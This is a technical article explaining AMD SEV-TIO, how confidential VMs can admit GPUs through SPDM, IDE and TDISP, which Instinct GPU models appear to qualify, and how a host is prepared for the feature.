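# AMD SEV-TIO and trusted device assignment for Instinct GPUs

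## What a confidential VM protects and why a GPU falls outside it

AMD SEV-TIO is a security feature of AMD's server processors that lets a confidential virtual machine (VM) exchange data with a physical device, such as a GPU, without passing that data through memory the cloud operator can read. A VM is a computer defined in software. A cloud operator runs many VMs on one server under a control program, the hypervisor, which can ordinarily read and change everything inside them. With a confidential VM, the hardware prevents the operator's software from reading the VM's memory and processor state, or from altering them undetected.

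AMD protects confidential VMs with SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging). This protection ends at the edge of the processor. SEV-TIO extends it to devices on PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its graphics, network and storage hardware. AMD now calls the extension Trusted I/O in its overview of the SEV technologies and lists it as new in the EPYC 9005 generation of server processors. AMD's Instinct GPUs, which are data-centre accelerators for AI and scientific computing, are obvious candidates for this protection.

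When a tenant rents a server to run a language model, the model's weights and the users' prompts arrive encrypted. They are decrypted inside the confidential VM, where the hypervisor cannot read them. But the model runs on the GPU. Without SEV-TIO or a protocol of the GPU's own, the VM has to send the weights and prompts through memory that the hypervisor can read, over an unencrypted link, to a device whose settings the operator controls. AMD's 2025 sales brief for SEV lists attached GPUs among the places where data in use is traditionally vulnerable.

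### How SEV-SNP guards memory

Engineers call the VM the guest, and the machine and software beneath it the host. Each SEV-SNP guest has its own random encryption key. The AMD Secure Processor (ASP), a small controller on the processor chip that runs AMD-signed firmware, manages these keys, and software on the main cores cannot read them. An encryption engine in each memory controller encrypts data before it leaves the chip for the memory modules and decrypts it when it returns. The memory controller selects the key using the address space identifier (ASID), a number that accompanies every memory access a guest makes. Data in the chip's caches is not encrypted, but guests with different ASIDs have logically separate caches, according to AMD's firmware interface for SEV-SNP.

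A VM must share some of its memory to communicate with anything outside it. The guest therefore divides its memory into private and shared pages (blocks of 4 kilobytes) and marks which are which with a bit in its page tables called the C-bit. Private pages hold programs and sensitive data, encrypted with the guest's key. Shared pages are not encrypted with that key, so the hypervisor and devices can read and write them. According to the white paper *AMD SEV-SNP* (AMD, 2020), most pages in a typical VM are private, and the guest shares only the few it needs for outside communication.

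A hostile hypervisor can still overwrite an encrypted page with junk or with an older copy of the same ciphertext. SEV-SNP therefore adds an integrity rule that a guest reading a private page gets either the value it last wrote there or an exception, which is an error signal from the processor. The processor enforces this rule with the reverse map table (RMP). *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, says the RMP holds a 16-byte entry for every 4-kilobyte page. That comes to about 4 gigabytes for each terabyte of memory. Each entry records whether the page belongs to the hypervisor, the ASP or a particular guest and, for a guest's page, the guest address at which it must appear. When a guest uses private memory, the processor translates the address, looks up the entry for the resulting physical page, and blocks the access if the owner or address does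 not match.

Software cannot write to the RMP directly. The hypervisor assigns and reclaims pages with the RMPUPDATE instruction, and once it has assigned a page to a guest, it can no longer write to it. It can still read the page, but it gets ciphertext.

The hypervisor still controls the page tables that map guest addresses to physical memory, and it could remap an address already in use to a different page. Each RMP entry therefore has a Validated bit. The hardware clears this bit whenever the hypervisor creates an entry for a guest, and the guest sets it with the PVALIDATE instruction before using the page. Suppose guest address A maps to physical page X, and the guest has validated it. The hypervisor then assigns another page, Y, to the same address and changes the page tables so that A maps to Y. At the next access to A, Y's Validated bit is clear, so the hardware raises an exception.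 Because the guest has already validated A, it can treat the exception as a sign of attack and shut down. This defence works only if the guest never validates the same address twice. SEV-TIO uses the same bit for a GPU's registers, which it maps into the guest as private pages.

These protections are of little use to a tenant who cannot tell whether the operator has switched them on, so the ASP provides evidence in a guest report. When a guest starts, the ASP computes a cryptographic digest of the initial contents and layout of its memory. The guest receives keys for exchanging messages with the ASP, which the hypervisor carries but cannot read. The guest can use this channel to request a report at any time. The report contains the digest, the guest's policy (such as whether the host may debug it), firmware versions, and 512 bits chosen by the guest. The ASP signs it with a key derived from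 a secret in the chip and from the firmware versions, so older firmware cannot sign a report as a newer version.

The tenant with valuable weights would use the report to check the VM before giving it the key that decrypts them. The VM generates a key pair, puts a hash of the public key into the 512 free bits, and sends the report to the tenant's key server. The server checks AMD's certificates, the signature, the digest and the versions. It encrypts the decryption key so that only this VM can open it, and does so only after these checks pass. The server has now verified the processor and the VM's starting software, but it has no evidence about the GPU to which the VM will send the weights next.

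### Why an ordinary GPU stays in shared memory

A hypervisor can assign a physical GPU to a guest, and the guest's own driver then operates it. The guest's processor cores access the GPU's registers and memory through addresses, using memory-mapped I/O (MMIO). The GPU reads and writes system memory on its own, using direct memory access (DMA). DMA requests pass through the IOMMU, the hardware that translates the addresses devices use. Under SEV-SNP, the IOMMU also checks them against the RMP.

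SEV-SNP alone does not record which devices a guest trusts. As AMD (2023) explains in the white paper *AMD SEV-TIO*, SEV-SNP treats every device access as if host software had made it. A device's write to a private page fails the ownership check, and encryption prevents the device from reading the page's plaintext. This protects the guest against malicious devices and against benign devices that a malicious host has misprogrammed, but it also keeps the guest's own GPU from accessing the guest's private memory.

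The way around this is a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory through which the guest copies data to and from the device. A block of model weights takes this route:

1. The weights sit in private memory, where the GPU cannot reach them. The guest reserves space for a copy in the bounce buffer.
2. A processor core copies the block. The memory controller decrypts the private pages with the guest's key as the core reads them, and the copy goes into shared pages without the protection of that key.
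3. The guest's driver gives the GPU the address of the copy and starts the transfer. These register accesses are shared too, so host software can observe them.
4. The GPU sends its DMA reads. The IOMMU translates the address, finds in the RMP that the page belongs to the hypervisor, and lets the reads through.
5. The weights cross the PCIe link in the clear and arrive in the GPU's memory.

Results come back the same way, with the GPU writing to the bounce buffer and the guest copying them into private memory. The extra copy uses processor time and memory bandwidth for every byte transferred. SEV-SNP itself adds little overhead by comparison when work stays inside the processor. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* reports a loss of about 4% on an estimated integer benchmark and 2% on server-side Java, both on third-generation EPYC chips.

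The security problem is worse than the delay. Host software can read the weights in the bounce buffer, or change them before the GPU fetches them. The guest can protect data sent to a disk or network card by encrypting it first, because those devices only store or forward it. A GPU has to compute on plaintext, so it would need its own key and a protected way to agree on that key with the guest. The guest would also need proof that the key is held by a genuine GPU with sound firmware. Each maker could invent a protocol for this, but the guest would still have to copy data through shared memory.

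### The direct path

With SEV-TIO, the same block of weights stays in private memory, and the guest makes no copy of it. The guest's driver gives the GPU the address of the block itself through registers that now count as private pages. The GPU then sends a DMA read over an encrypted link. The read carries the GPU's requester ID, the number that identifies a device function on PCIe. The IOMMU uses this number to find a secure device table entry (SDTE), which identifies the guest the GPU serves. Only the ASP, not the hypervisor, can write to this table. The IOMMU then performs the RMP check as though the guest had made the access. The page belongs to that guest, so the check succeeds, the memory controller decrypts the data, and the weights travel back over the encrypted link.

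Under AMD's *SEV-TIO Firmware Interface Specification* (2025), the IOMMU blocks all device access to private memory until the guest grants it through a protected message to the ASP.

These documents describe a design but do not show it running on a particular GPU. The 2023 white paper presents its contents as goals, and AMD labels the 2025 specification a technical preview whose later versions may break compatibility. AMD's sales brief advertises Trusted I/O for GPUs that support TDISP, the PCIe protocol for admitting a device into a confidential VM. The direct path therefore requires a GPU that supports TDISP as well as a suitable EPYC processor.

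### SPDM, IDE and TDISP

SEV-TIO uses industry standards for the device side, so one design can work with GPUs, network cards and storage devices from any maker.

A dishonest host could present a counterfeit GPU, or a real one with old and vulnerable firmware. To guard against this, the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) has the device authenticate itself with a chain of certificates that leads back to its manufacturer and report measurements, such as digests of its loaded firmware. The two sides then agree on session keys and encrypt later messages. On AMD systems, the ASP conducts this exchange with the device. Host software carries the packets between them through a mailbox in the device's PCIe configuration space. It can delay the session packets, but it cannot read them or forge new ones. The industry body DMTF develops SPDM, and ISO and IEC published it as an international standard,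 *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts PCIe traffic with AES-GCM, which also detects alterations. Only the device and the root port, the processor's end of the link, hold the keys, which the ASP and the device negotiate through their SPDM session. Anyone who intercepts the traffic at a switch or with a probe gets only ciphertext. CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) describes three flaws in the protection against tampering that can lead a receiver to accept stale or incorrect data, and lists AMD among the affected vendors.

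The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) protects the configuration of a device assigned to a trusted execution environment (TEE), such as a confidential VM. A genuine GPU on an encrypted link could still leak data if the host changed its settings after the guest had checked them, for example by moving the address ranges of its registers. TDISP therefore lets the host-side security manager lock the settings before the guest checks them. Once they are locked, any security-relevant change either has no effect or puts the interface into an error state, in which it must block further access to the guest's data. The guest can then examine the certificates, the measurements and an interface report, which describes how the device's registers map into memory. When the assignment ends, the device must erase the guest's private data before it becomes available to another guest.

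TDISP calls the unit assigned to a guest a TEE device interface (TDI). A TDI may be a whole GPU or a virtual function. The PCIe feature SR-IOV lets a device divide itself into virtual functions while the host's driver keeps the physical function. The device security manager (DSM) controls the state of each TDI. The TEE security manager (TSM) acts for the guests on the host side and directs the DSM; on AMD systems, the ASP fills this role. The DSM can be inside the GPU, but the Linux kernel's *PCI Trusted Execution Environment Security Manager (TSM)* documentation also allows a PCIe switch port to serve as the DSM for the devices below it.

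### Whom the tenant must trust

Without a GPU, the tenant of an SEV-SNP guest has to trust AMD's processor chip, the firmware on the ASP, and the software inside the VM. In its 2020 threat model, AMD assumes that everything else is malicious and may conspire: the BIOS, the hypervisor, the host's drivers, other VMs and all PCI devices. For earlier versions of SEV, AMD assumed that the hypervisor might have exploitable bugs but was not malicious.

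The threat model has limits that no device extension removes. The host can always refuse to run the guest. SEV-SNP does not hide every trace of a program's activity, such as its memory access patterns, and attacks on the memory bus of a running machine are out of scope. AMD applied that last exclusion in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* notice, where it declined to issue a fix for an attack that required physical access to the motherboard.

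A tenant that admits a GPU must also trust the GPU's hardware, its firmware, including the DSM, and the authority that certifies the device's identity. The tenant must also decide which firmware measurements are acceptable, or trust someone else to decide. The hypervisor, the host's driver for the physical function, and any switches between the processor and GPU remain untrusted. A Linux patch by AMD's Kardashevskiy (2026), in *coco/sev-guest*, describes admitting a device as accepting it into the guest's trusted computing base, the set of components on which the guest's security depends.

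AMD makes the Instinct GPU as well as the CPU, so the tenant need not trust another company, but does have to trust a second body of AMD firmware that could have flaws. A faulty or compromised GPU that works through a bounce buffer can misuse the data it receives, but with direct access it can also read or corrupt any private page that the guest has opened to it. The checks before admission therefore matter more than they would for an ordinary device.

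SEV-TIO applies to PCIe devices, and Instinct products differ in how they connect to the processor. Most are OAM modules, which server makers mount in groups on a common board. The years below are launch years, except for the MI455X and MI430X, which show AMD's planned launch year.

| Product | Year | Form |
|---|---|---|
| MI300X | 2023 | GPU, OAM module |
| MI300A | 2023 | CPU and GPU in one socketed package |
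| MI325X | 2024 | GPU, OAM module |
| MI350X | 2025 | GPU, OAM module |
| MI355X | 2025 | GPU, OAM module |
| MI350P | 2026 | GPU, PCIe card |
| MI455X | 2026 | GPU module for rack-scale AI systems |
| MI430X | 2026 | GPU module for supercomputers |

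## Which Instinct GPUs could qualify

The ASP will connect to a GPU only if the GPU implements the device side of SPDM, IDE and TDISP. Host software cannot supply a missing feature, because the identity key, the encryption engine and the mechanism for locking settings are all part of the device. In its data sheets and white papers, AMD names some of these features for some Instinct models, but elsewhere it uses broader terms that might not cover them.

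### What the GPU must provide

Under AMD's firmware specification, when host software asks the ASP to connect to a device, the ASP opens an SPDM session, sets up IDE streams and checks for TDISP. If the GPU lacks the capabilities for any of these, the ASP returns the error INVALID_CONFIG and the connection fails.

For the SPDM session, the GPU needs a DSM that can authenticate itself and the mailbox that carries SPDM packets. PCIe calls this mailbox Data Object Exchange (DOE), and it belongs to the device's function 0. The GPU and the ASP also need algorithms in common. The ASP supports the following:

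- signatures with 3072-bit RSA, or with ECDSA on the P-256 or P-384 curve
- SHA-256 and SHA-384 digests
- elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman key agreement on P-256 or P-384
- AES-GCM encryption with 128-bit or 256-bit keys

For IDE, the GPU must support selective streams, which run from the device to the root port through any switches between them. PCIe sorts traffic into classes so that some can have priority. The ASP sets up one stream for each class the device uses, and class 0 is compulsory.

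TDISP requires a state machine for every TDI. In the Unlocked state, the host can configure the TDI freely, but the TDI cannot access a guest's private memory. The Locked state freezes the settings, and the Run state permits DMA and register access. A fault or a forbidden change puts the TDI into the Error state.

The GPU must also keep a guest's data and work out of reach of the host's GPU driver. This is the hardest requirement to check. The ASP can detect that a GPU declares support for TDISP, but it cannot test whether the GPU's firmware enforces the isolation properly, so the guest has to trust AMD's firmware to do so.

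SR-IOV and encryption of the GPU's own memory are not among the conditions. A GPU without either could still pass the ASP's checks.

### Looking for the features in configuration space

Every PCIe function has a configuration space, a block of registers that software reads to identify the function and the features it supports. Optional features are listed there as capability structures. An administrator checking a candidate GPU would look for the DOE mailbox in function 0 and for the capabilities that indicate IDE and TDISP support. The mailbox alone is weak evidence of support for either, because other protocols also use it. AMD's 2023 white paper describes host software detecting TDISP through the device's capability registers.

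Linux does part of this search automatically. It represents each PCI device as a directory of small files, which, according to the kernel documentation, includes a `tsm/` subdirectory only if the device is a physical function that supports authentication. The subdirectory may also be missing because the host's TSM driver hasn't loaded yet. Once `/sys/class/tsm/tsm0` exists, according to the same documentation, tools can assume that a device without `tsm/` will never have one.

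When the administrator writes the TSM's name to the file `tsm/connect`, the kernel tries to establish a connection, which typically includes an SPDM session and may include IDE. On an AMD host the ASP is the TSM, so an unsuitable GPU would fail at this step. A successful connection is much better evidence that a GPU is suitable than a capability bit is.

A tenant cannot make the same check from inside a VM, because host software emulates the configuration space that the guest sees. A dishonest host could therefore show a capability that the GPU does not have. The tenant has to wait for the evidence that the ASP attests to.

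### The MI300X, MI325X, MI350X and MI355X

The MI300X and MI325X use the third generation of CDNA, AMD's data-centre GPU architecture, and the MI350 series uses the fourth. In the white paper *Introducing AMD CDNA 4 Architecture*, AMD says that an MI350 server has the same layout as the previous generation, with eight GPUs connected to one another and each linked to the host over PCIe 5.0. The MI300X and MI325X therefore have the kind of host link that SEV-TIO requires.

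AMD also compares how the two generations partition a GPU. Neither the link nor the partitions show whether an MI300X has a DSM, since GPUs without TDISP can have both. AMD doesn't mention TDISP or IDE when discussing the older GPUs in the white paper, but this is weak evidence because the paper is about their successors. Owners of an MI300X server can get better evidence from the GPU's configuration space.

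The MI350X and MI355X share a design and differ mainly in power and cooling. The MI350X is air-cooled and draws up to 1,000 watts, while the MI355X is liquid-cooled and draws up to 1,400 watts. Seven of each GPU's eight high-speed links connect it to other GPUs over Infinity Fabric, and the eighth operates as a 16-lane PCIe 5.0 link to the host. AMD's specification table includes SR-IOV for both GPUs but has no entry for TDISP or IDE.

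The data sheets have more to offer on security. AMD's data sheet for the MI350X and AMD's data sheet for the MI355X, both from 2025, share the same passage, which names these features:

- Device Secure Boot, so that only trusted firmware runs on the GPU
- Secure Update and Recovery, which applies the same rule when an operator replaces or restores firmware
- DICE identity and attestation, which verify that the GPU is authentic
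- SR-IOV, for sharing a GPU among VMs
- Infinity Fabric Link security, for traffic between GPUs

DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) is an industry method for giving a device an identity that depends on its firmware. At startup, the device combines a secret in its chip with a digest of the first code it will run, and derives a key from the result. If someone changes that code, the device derives a different key, which doesn't match the certificate for the old one.

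Of the listed features, DICE is the closest to what SEV-TIO needs, because it could supply the certificates and measurements that an SPDM session carries. But AMD does not state in the data sheets which protocol carries the GPU's identity or who receives it. AMD calls the feature "platform-level", which may mean that the server's management controller checks the GPU at startup. A check by the operator's own controller is of little use to a tenant who does not trust the operator. AMD does not mention SPDM, TDISP, IDE or GPU memory encryption in either data sheet.

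### The MI350P and "Confidential AI"

The MI350P is a PCIe card for standard air-cooled servers. In *5 Reasons Why You Should Choose AMD Instinct MI350P PCIe Cards*, a sales document from May, AMD (2026) advises customers to combine the card with EPYC 9005 processors for "Confidential AI using AMD SEV" and promises that sensitive data will stay private and encrypted.

This could mean that the confidential VM admits the GPU through TDISP, which would protect the data all the way into the GPU. It could also mean only that a confidential VM runs on the CPU and exchanges data with the GPU through shared memory. In that case, the hypervisor could read the model's weights on their way to the GPU.

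Some details are consistent with TDISP support on the MI350P. AMD recommends pairing the card with the EPYC 9005, the processor generation for which its SEV overview lists "Trusted I/O via TDISP". AMD also writes that the MI350P can encrypt GPU communication. On the MI350X, the corresponding feature protects the Infinity Fabric links between GPUs, but the MI350P's brochure lists a single 16-lane PCIe 5.0 connection and no Infinity Fabric links. If the card encrypts its communication in hardware, it would have to encrypt PCIe traffic, which is what IDE does. The encryption claim could equally be left over from the MI350X text, which the sales document follows closely in its other security claims.

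The rest of the evidence favours the weaker meaning. In the document, AMD refers only to SEV, the general name for its confidential VM technology, and never names Trusted I/O, TDISP, IDE or SPDM. AMD also presents secure sharing of the GPU among tenants as a current feature there, but the brochure from the same month lists SR-IOV only as future support for up to four partitions and has no section on security. In the fine print of both documents, AMD warns that some of its technologies may need third-party enablement and advises buyers to confirm specific features with the system manufacturer.

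AMD's advice therefore covers only a confidential VM with a GPU attached. A buyer who needs TDISP should ask the server's maker for it by name and for a demonstration of the ASP connecting to the card.

### The MI455X and MI430X

AMD makes a stronger claim for the MI455X, the GPU used in the Helios rack design, which holds 72 of them and 18 EPYC 9006 processors. In the white paper *Introducing AMD CDNA 5 Architecture* (2026), AMD describes a root of trust in the GPU's silicon and support for SPDM. AMD also states that the MI455X, like its processors and network cards, supports a trusted execution environment "with Trusted I/O".

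AMD ties that name to TDISP in the SEV overview, which suggests that the MI455X implements TDISP. But AMD does not confirm this in the 24-page white paper. It does not mention TDISP, IDE or SEV there, or describe any component that performs the functions of a DSM.

AMD's mention of SPDM also does not establish that the MI455X qualifies. AMD credits SPDM with preventing the use of untrusted firmware, but SPDM only carries evidence about the firmware to a verifier, while secure boot blocks untrusted firmware. SPDM can also run over several kinds of connection, so a GPU may use it with the server's management controller over a separate bus without offering the mailbox that the ASP uses. AMD does not state which connection the MI455X supports.

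AMD also writes that partitions securely isolate VMs on the same GPU and that SR-IOV adds further protection. When describing the network between GPUs, it writes that a guest does not need to trust the host's operating system. TDISP is designed to remove that need for trust, but AMD does not explain how the GPU does so.

AMD (2026) also advertises DICE identity, runtime attestation, memory encryption and "universal link encryption" in its July sales material, *Five Reasons AMD Helios Is the Foundation for Hyperscale and Sovereign AI*. Runtime attestation presumably means the GPU can report its state while operating, not only at startup. A guest would need this because it may receive the GPU long after the server has started.

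Memory encryption would protect data in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips inside its package. AMD does not specify the algorithm or say whether each guest has its own key or whether the GPU detects tampering. Such encryption mainly hinders physical probing, which is already harder with stacks inside a package than with a server's plug-in memory modules. The GPU decrypts data for any request it accepts, so it must rely on access checks to stop a hostile host driver from reading memory through it.

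The MI430X, a GPU for scientific computing and sovereign AI, will come later. AMD's page for the MI400 series now gives 2027 as the expected date and lists no security features for this model. According to the Tom's Hardware article *AMD touts Instinct MI430X, MI440X, and MI455X AI accelerators*, AMD will pair it with EPYC "Venice-X" processors. Neither source identifies the link between the GPU and the processor, so it is unclear whether the MI430X shares the MI455X's unusual host connection.

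### A host link that is not PCIe

SEV-TIO is for PCIe devices, but the MI455X connects to its host processor over Infinity Fabric. AMD's CDNA 5 white paper describes this connection as a dedicated 16-lane link that carries 256 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. Chips and Cheese's *AMD's Instinct MI455X* and XPU.pub's *Ain't Too Proud* both describe it as a replacement for the earlier PCIe connection. The GPU still has interfaces that can operate as PCIe 6.0, but AMD describes them only as connections for network cards. In Helios, the network cards use UALink instead of PCIe.

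TDISP is part of the PCIe standard, and Linux kernel developers cite it as section 11 of revision 7.0. AMD's SEV-TIO design also relies on the PCIe mailbox, IDE and the requester ID. Host software identifies a device to the ASP by its PCIe routing ID, PCIe segment and root port number.

A GPU connected over Infinity Fabric can keep its configuration space, mailbox and requester ID if software still sees it as a PCIe function. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* describes the link as effectively PCIe 6.0 with cache coherency, which means the hardware keeps cached copies of the same data consistent.

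It is less certain that CDNA 5 GPUs encrypt the link to the host. The CDNA 5 white paper describes only one link encryption unit, in the interface that carries traffic between GPUs. AMD's "universal link encryption" might include the host link, but AMD does not list the links it covers.

Revision 0.91 of the firmware specification, from July 2025, requires the ASP to reject a device that cannot support IDE streams, and it provides no alternative for other kinds of link. The MI455X could therefore enter a guest through SEV-TIO only if its Infinity Fabric link offered IDE streams or AMD used newer rules.

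A lack of encryption on a direct link would matter, though less than for a card behind a PCIe switch. Host software cannot tap the wires of a direct link, so an eavesdropper would need access to the circuit board. But IDE also ties the traffic to the device that the ASP authenticated, since only that device holds the keys. Without IDE, the ASP would need another way to confirm that DMA requests come from the same GPU that presented the certificates.

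The MI455X is cache-coherent with the processor, which can cache the GPU's memory much as it caches its own. In AMD's published design, a guest reaches a device through MMIO ranges, and the ASP marks their pages as validated at the guest's request. The white paper does not explain whether this procedure also covers GPU memory that processor cores can cache, or which checks keep the hypervisor and other guests from accessing it. The problem is more acute for the MI300A, whose CPU and GPU share one memory.

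The MI350 series has the PCIe link that SEV-TIO requires, but AMD's documents do not attribute Trusted I/O to it. They do attribute Trusted I/O to the MI455X, but the published specification does not cover that GPU's host link.

### Virtual functions and a hostile host driver

A TDI can be a virtual function, a physical function, a function of a device without SR-IOV or an entire device (Wu, 2022, *Exploring I/O Support for Virtualization-Based Trusted Execution Environment*). The MI350P could therefore qualify before AMD adds SR-IOV, if one guest receives the whole card.

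AMD nevertheless calls SR-IOV a natural way to implement TDISP, with each virtual function as a TDI. On Instinct GPUs, each virtual function corresponds to a partition with its own compute dies, the chips that do the calculations, and a share of the memory. AMD gives these sizes in its CDNA 4 and CDNA 5 white papers:

| Partitions | Compute dies per VM | Memory per VM, MI350X and MI355X | Memory per VM, MI455X |
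|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 288 GB | 432 GB |
| 2 | 4 | 144 GB | 216 GB |
| 4 | 2 | 72 GB | 108 GB |
| 8 | 1 | 36 GB | 54 GB |

Partitions do not always have physically separate memory. With eight partitions, the MI455X runs in a mode AMD calls NPS2, which on the MI350 series divides the memory into two pools. If NPS2 works the same way on the MI455X, four VMs share each pool, and only the GPU's address translation keeps their data apart.

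The virtual functions also share the link to the host. The ASP sets up IDE streams for a device as a whole, not for each TDI, so the traffic of all the guests on one GPU uses the same keys. The encryption protects this traffic from outsiders but does not separate the guests from one another. The IOMMU relies on the requester ID in each DMA request to separate them, so the GPU must never send a request from one function under another function's ID.

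SR-IOV by itself separates tenants from each other but leaves control with the host's driver, which creates the virtual functions and assigns their resources. TDISP locks the TDI's settings, which removes the part of the driver's control that could expose a guest. AMD explains that the GPU's maker can also define error conditions beyond those in the standard.

AMD's CDNA white papers do not spell out what this means for an Instinct GPU. The general rule implies that the firmware would have to prevent a hostile physical-function driver from doing at least the following:

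- reading or changing the GPU memory of a locked TDI, whether directly or with the GPU's copy engines
- moving memory or compute dies from a locked TDI to another function
- inspecting a guest's computation through debugging or profiling features
- loading new firmware after the guest has checked the measurements, while the TDI continues to run
- passing a TDI to another guest before the GPU has erased the first guest's data from its memory, caches and registers

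The hypervisor may still take a TDI back at any time, even if the guest does not respond.

A data sheet that lists SR-IOV is not evidence that the GPU supports TDISP. In the table below, "documented" means that AMD names the feature in a data sheet, brochure or architecture white paper. "Advertised" means that AMD names it only in sales material, or uses a label without identifying the mechanism. "Not stated" means that the source in that row does not mention the feature, though the hardware may still have it.

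| GPU | Feature | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI300X, MI325X | PCIe host link | AMD, CDNA 4 white paper | Documented |
| MI300X, MI325X | TDISP, IDE | AMD, CDNA 4 white paper | Not stated |
| MI350X, MI355X | PCIe host link, SR-IOV | AMD, CDNA 4 white paper | Documented |
| MI350X, MI355X | Secure boot, DICE identity | AMD, MI350X data sheet; AMD, MI355X data sheet | Documented |
| MI350X, MI355X | SPDM, TDISP, IDE, memory encryption | AMD, MI350X data sheet; AMD, MI355X data sheet | Not stated |
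| MI350P | PCIe host link | AMD, brochure | Documented |
| MI350P | SR-IOV | AMD, brochure | Documented as future support |
| MI350P | Secure boot, DICE identity, "Confidential AI" | AMD, sales document | Advertised |
| MI350P | SPDM, TDISP, IDE, GPU memory encryption | AMD, sales document; AMD, brochure | Not stated |
| MI455X | Infinity Fabric host link, SPDM, SR-IOV | AMD, CDNA 5 white paper | Documented |
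| MI455X | Trusted I/O | AMD, CDNA 5 white paper | Advertised |
| MI455X | DICE identity, memory encryption, link encryption | AMD, Helios sales document | Advertised |
| MI455X | TDISP, IDE | AMD, CDNA 5 white paper | Not stated |
| MI430X | Host link, security features | AMD, MI400 series page | Not stated |

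## Preparing the host and encrypting the PCIe link

An operator with a suitable GPU must prepare the server before any guest can use the direct path. The processor and its firmware must support SEV-TIO, and host software must enable it when starting SEV-SNP. The ASP then opens an authenticated session with the GPU and encrypts the link to it. These steps do not involve a guest, and after them the GPU still cannot access any guest's private memory.

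### Processor, firmware and BIOS

AMD's SEV overview includes a table of processor generations that first lists Trusted I/O for the EPYC 9005. Hosts with an EPYC 7003 or 9004 can run SEV-SNP guests but cannot give them the direct path. The EPYC 8005 has a separate row, which does not list Trusted I/O. The row for the later EPYC 9006 does not list it either, but the table shows only what is new in each generation, so this does not mean that AMD removed it.

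Some EPYC 9005 processors may lack the required features. AMD warns in its revision guide for the series that feature support varies by part number, and it refers buyers to their customer representative.

The ASP also needs SEV firmware that implements the new commands. AMD offers version 1.58.06 for the EPYC 9005 on its overview page, but does not state there which version introduced SEV-TIO. Host software should therefore query the machine, and AMD defines two checks for this in the firmware specification:

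- The IOMMU reports whether the host hardware supports SEV-TIO.
- The FEATURE_INFO command reports whether the loaded SEV firmware supports it, in bit 1 of a value named `Fn80000024_EBX_x00`.

If only the firmware check fails, newer firmware may solve the problem. If the IOMMU check fails on a processor that should pass, the operator needs to ask the server's maker.

The BIOS must allow SEV-SNP in the first place. A Dell manual on ManualsLib shows the settings an administrator is likely to meet:

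- *Secured Nested Paging (SNP)* turns on the hardware support for SEV-SNP.
- *SNP Memory Coverage* determines how much of the server's memory the RMP covers.
- *Minimum SEV non-ES ASID* divides the ASIDs between guests that use the oldest form of SEV and newer kinds. SEV-SNP guests can use only the numbers below this value, so a value of 1 leaves none for them.
- *IOMMU support* makes the BIOS create the table that tells the operating system where the IOMMUs are. Dell enables it by default.

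Some BIOS menus also have a master switch called SEV Control. AMD (2024) originally listed the setting as "Disable" in its EPYC 9005 tuning guide, then corrected it to "Enable" in the April 2025 version. Administrators who configured servers from an older copy should check this setting.

Host software enables Trusted I/O through commands to the ASP, and AMD does not describe a separate BIOS switch for it in the firmware specification. A server maker could still hide or disable the PCIe functions that SEV-TIO needs, so a buyer should ask for a demonstration on the exact server model and BIOS version.

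### The TIO_EN flag

Host software must send the ASP the SNP_INIT_EX command before SEV-SNP can run. The command can also build the RMP. SEV-TIO adds a one-bit flag to this command, TIO_EN, which determines what the firmware writes in the RMP for MMIO pages.

When TIO_EN is 0, the firmware marks these pages as "HV-fixed", which means the hypervisor can use them but cannot assign them to an SEV-SNP guest. When TIO_EN is 1, the firmware leaves them in the ordinary Hypervisor state, and the hypervisor can later assign them to a guest like memory pages.

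AMD does not explain why the pages are otherwise fixed, but the integrity rule of SEV-SNP suggests a reason. A guest relies on a private page to return whatever it last wrote there. Device registers do not behave like this, and writing to one may start an operation or send data out of the machine. If a hostile hypervisor could map a device's registers where a guest expects private memory, the guest might write secrets to the device. Without SEV-TIO, no guest has a legitimate use for a private MMIO page, so the firmware can forbid them all. SEV-TIO gives guests a legitimate use for these pages, but a guest must ask the ASP to validate each one before using it.

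The TIO_EN setting lasts as long as the RMP. A second flag, INIT_RMP, controls whether the firmware builds a new table. If host software restarts SEV-SNP with INIT_RMP set to 0, the old table remains, and the software must use the same TIO_EN value as before or the firmware returns an RMP_INIT_REQUIRED error. A table built without SEV-TIO has fixed entries for every device page, and changing TIO_EN would not change them.

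Rebuilding the RMP erases the record of which guest owns which page, so no SEV-SNP guest can keep running during the rebuild. An operator who expects to use SEV-TIO later can avoid this interruption by setting TIO_EN from the start. The host must disconnect every connected device before it shuts SEV-SNP down, or the shutdown command fails with RECLAIM_REQUIRED.

The Linux kernel's SEV driver does the firmware check and sets TIO_EN itself. Other host software can use SNP_PLATFORM_STATUS to check whether SEV-TIO is enabled and whether it has finished initialising.

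### A specification still in preview

AMD released revision 0.70 of the firmware specification in May 2023, two months after the white paper, and revision 0.91 in July 2025. In the revision history, AMD describes the later changes as revised firmware support for the commands and return codes, and a revised explanation of how the parts work together. AMD's SEV overview still listed revision 0.91 as current in late August 2026, and there is no sign of a revision 1.0.

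Revision 0.91 is a technical preview, which makes it an awkward basis for a product, and AMD has already announced one change that will affect software. In this revision, a guest can use a device only with "guest paging" disabled, so it cannot supply its own page tables for the device. A later revision will add guest paging and extend the SDTE format to hold the extra settings.

The text also contradicts itself in places that matter to a developer:

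- In the overview chapter, AMD writes that SNP_INIT_EX initialises SEV-TIO in the IOMMUs. In the command reference, it gives this job to a separate command, TIO_INIT. Host software that sends both in that order satisfies either description.
- In the chapter on message transport, AMD names three status codes that tell the host which buffer is too small. None of them appears in the list of status codes, which has a single code for the purpose, EXPAND_BUFFER_LENGTH_REQUEST.
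- AMD describes the stream numbers in the device status as one byte each and, in the same entry, as 16 bits each.

A driver developer has to find out what the firmware really does in these cases, and should repeat the tests after each firmware update.

### Connecting the ASP to the GPU

After SNP_INIT_EX, host software uses the following commands to manage the connection:

| Command | Effect | Messages to the GPU |
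|---|---|---|
| TIO_STATUS | Reports whether SEV-TIO is on and how large the buffers must be | No |
| TIO_INIT | Enables SEV-TIO in the IOMMUs and PCIe root ports | No |
| TIO_DEV_CREATE | Creates the ASP's record of one device | No |
| TIO_DEV_CONNECT | Opens the SPDM session, sets up IDE and checks for TDISP | Yes |
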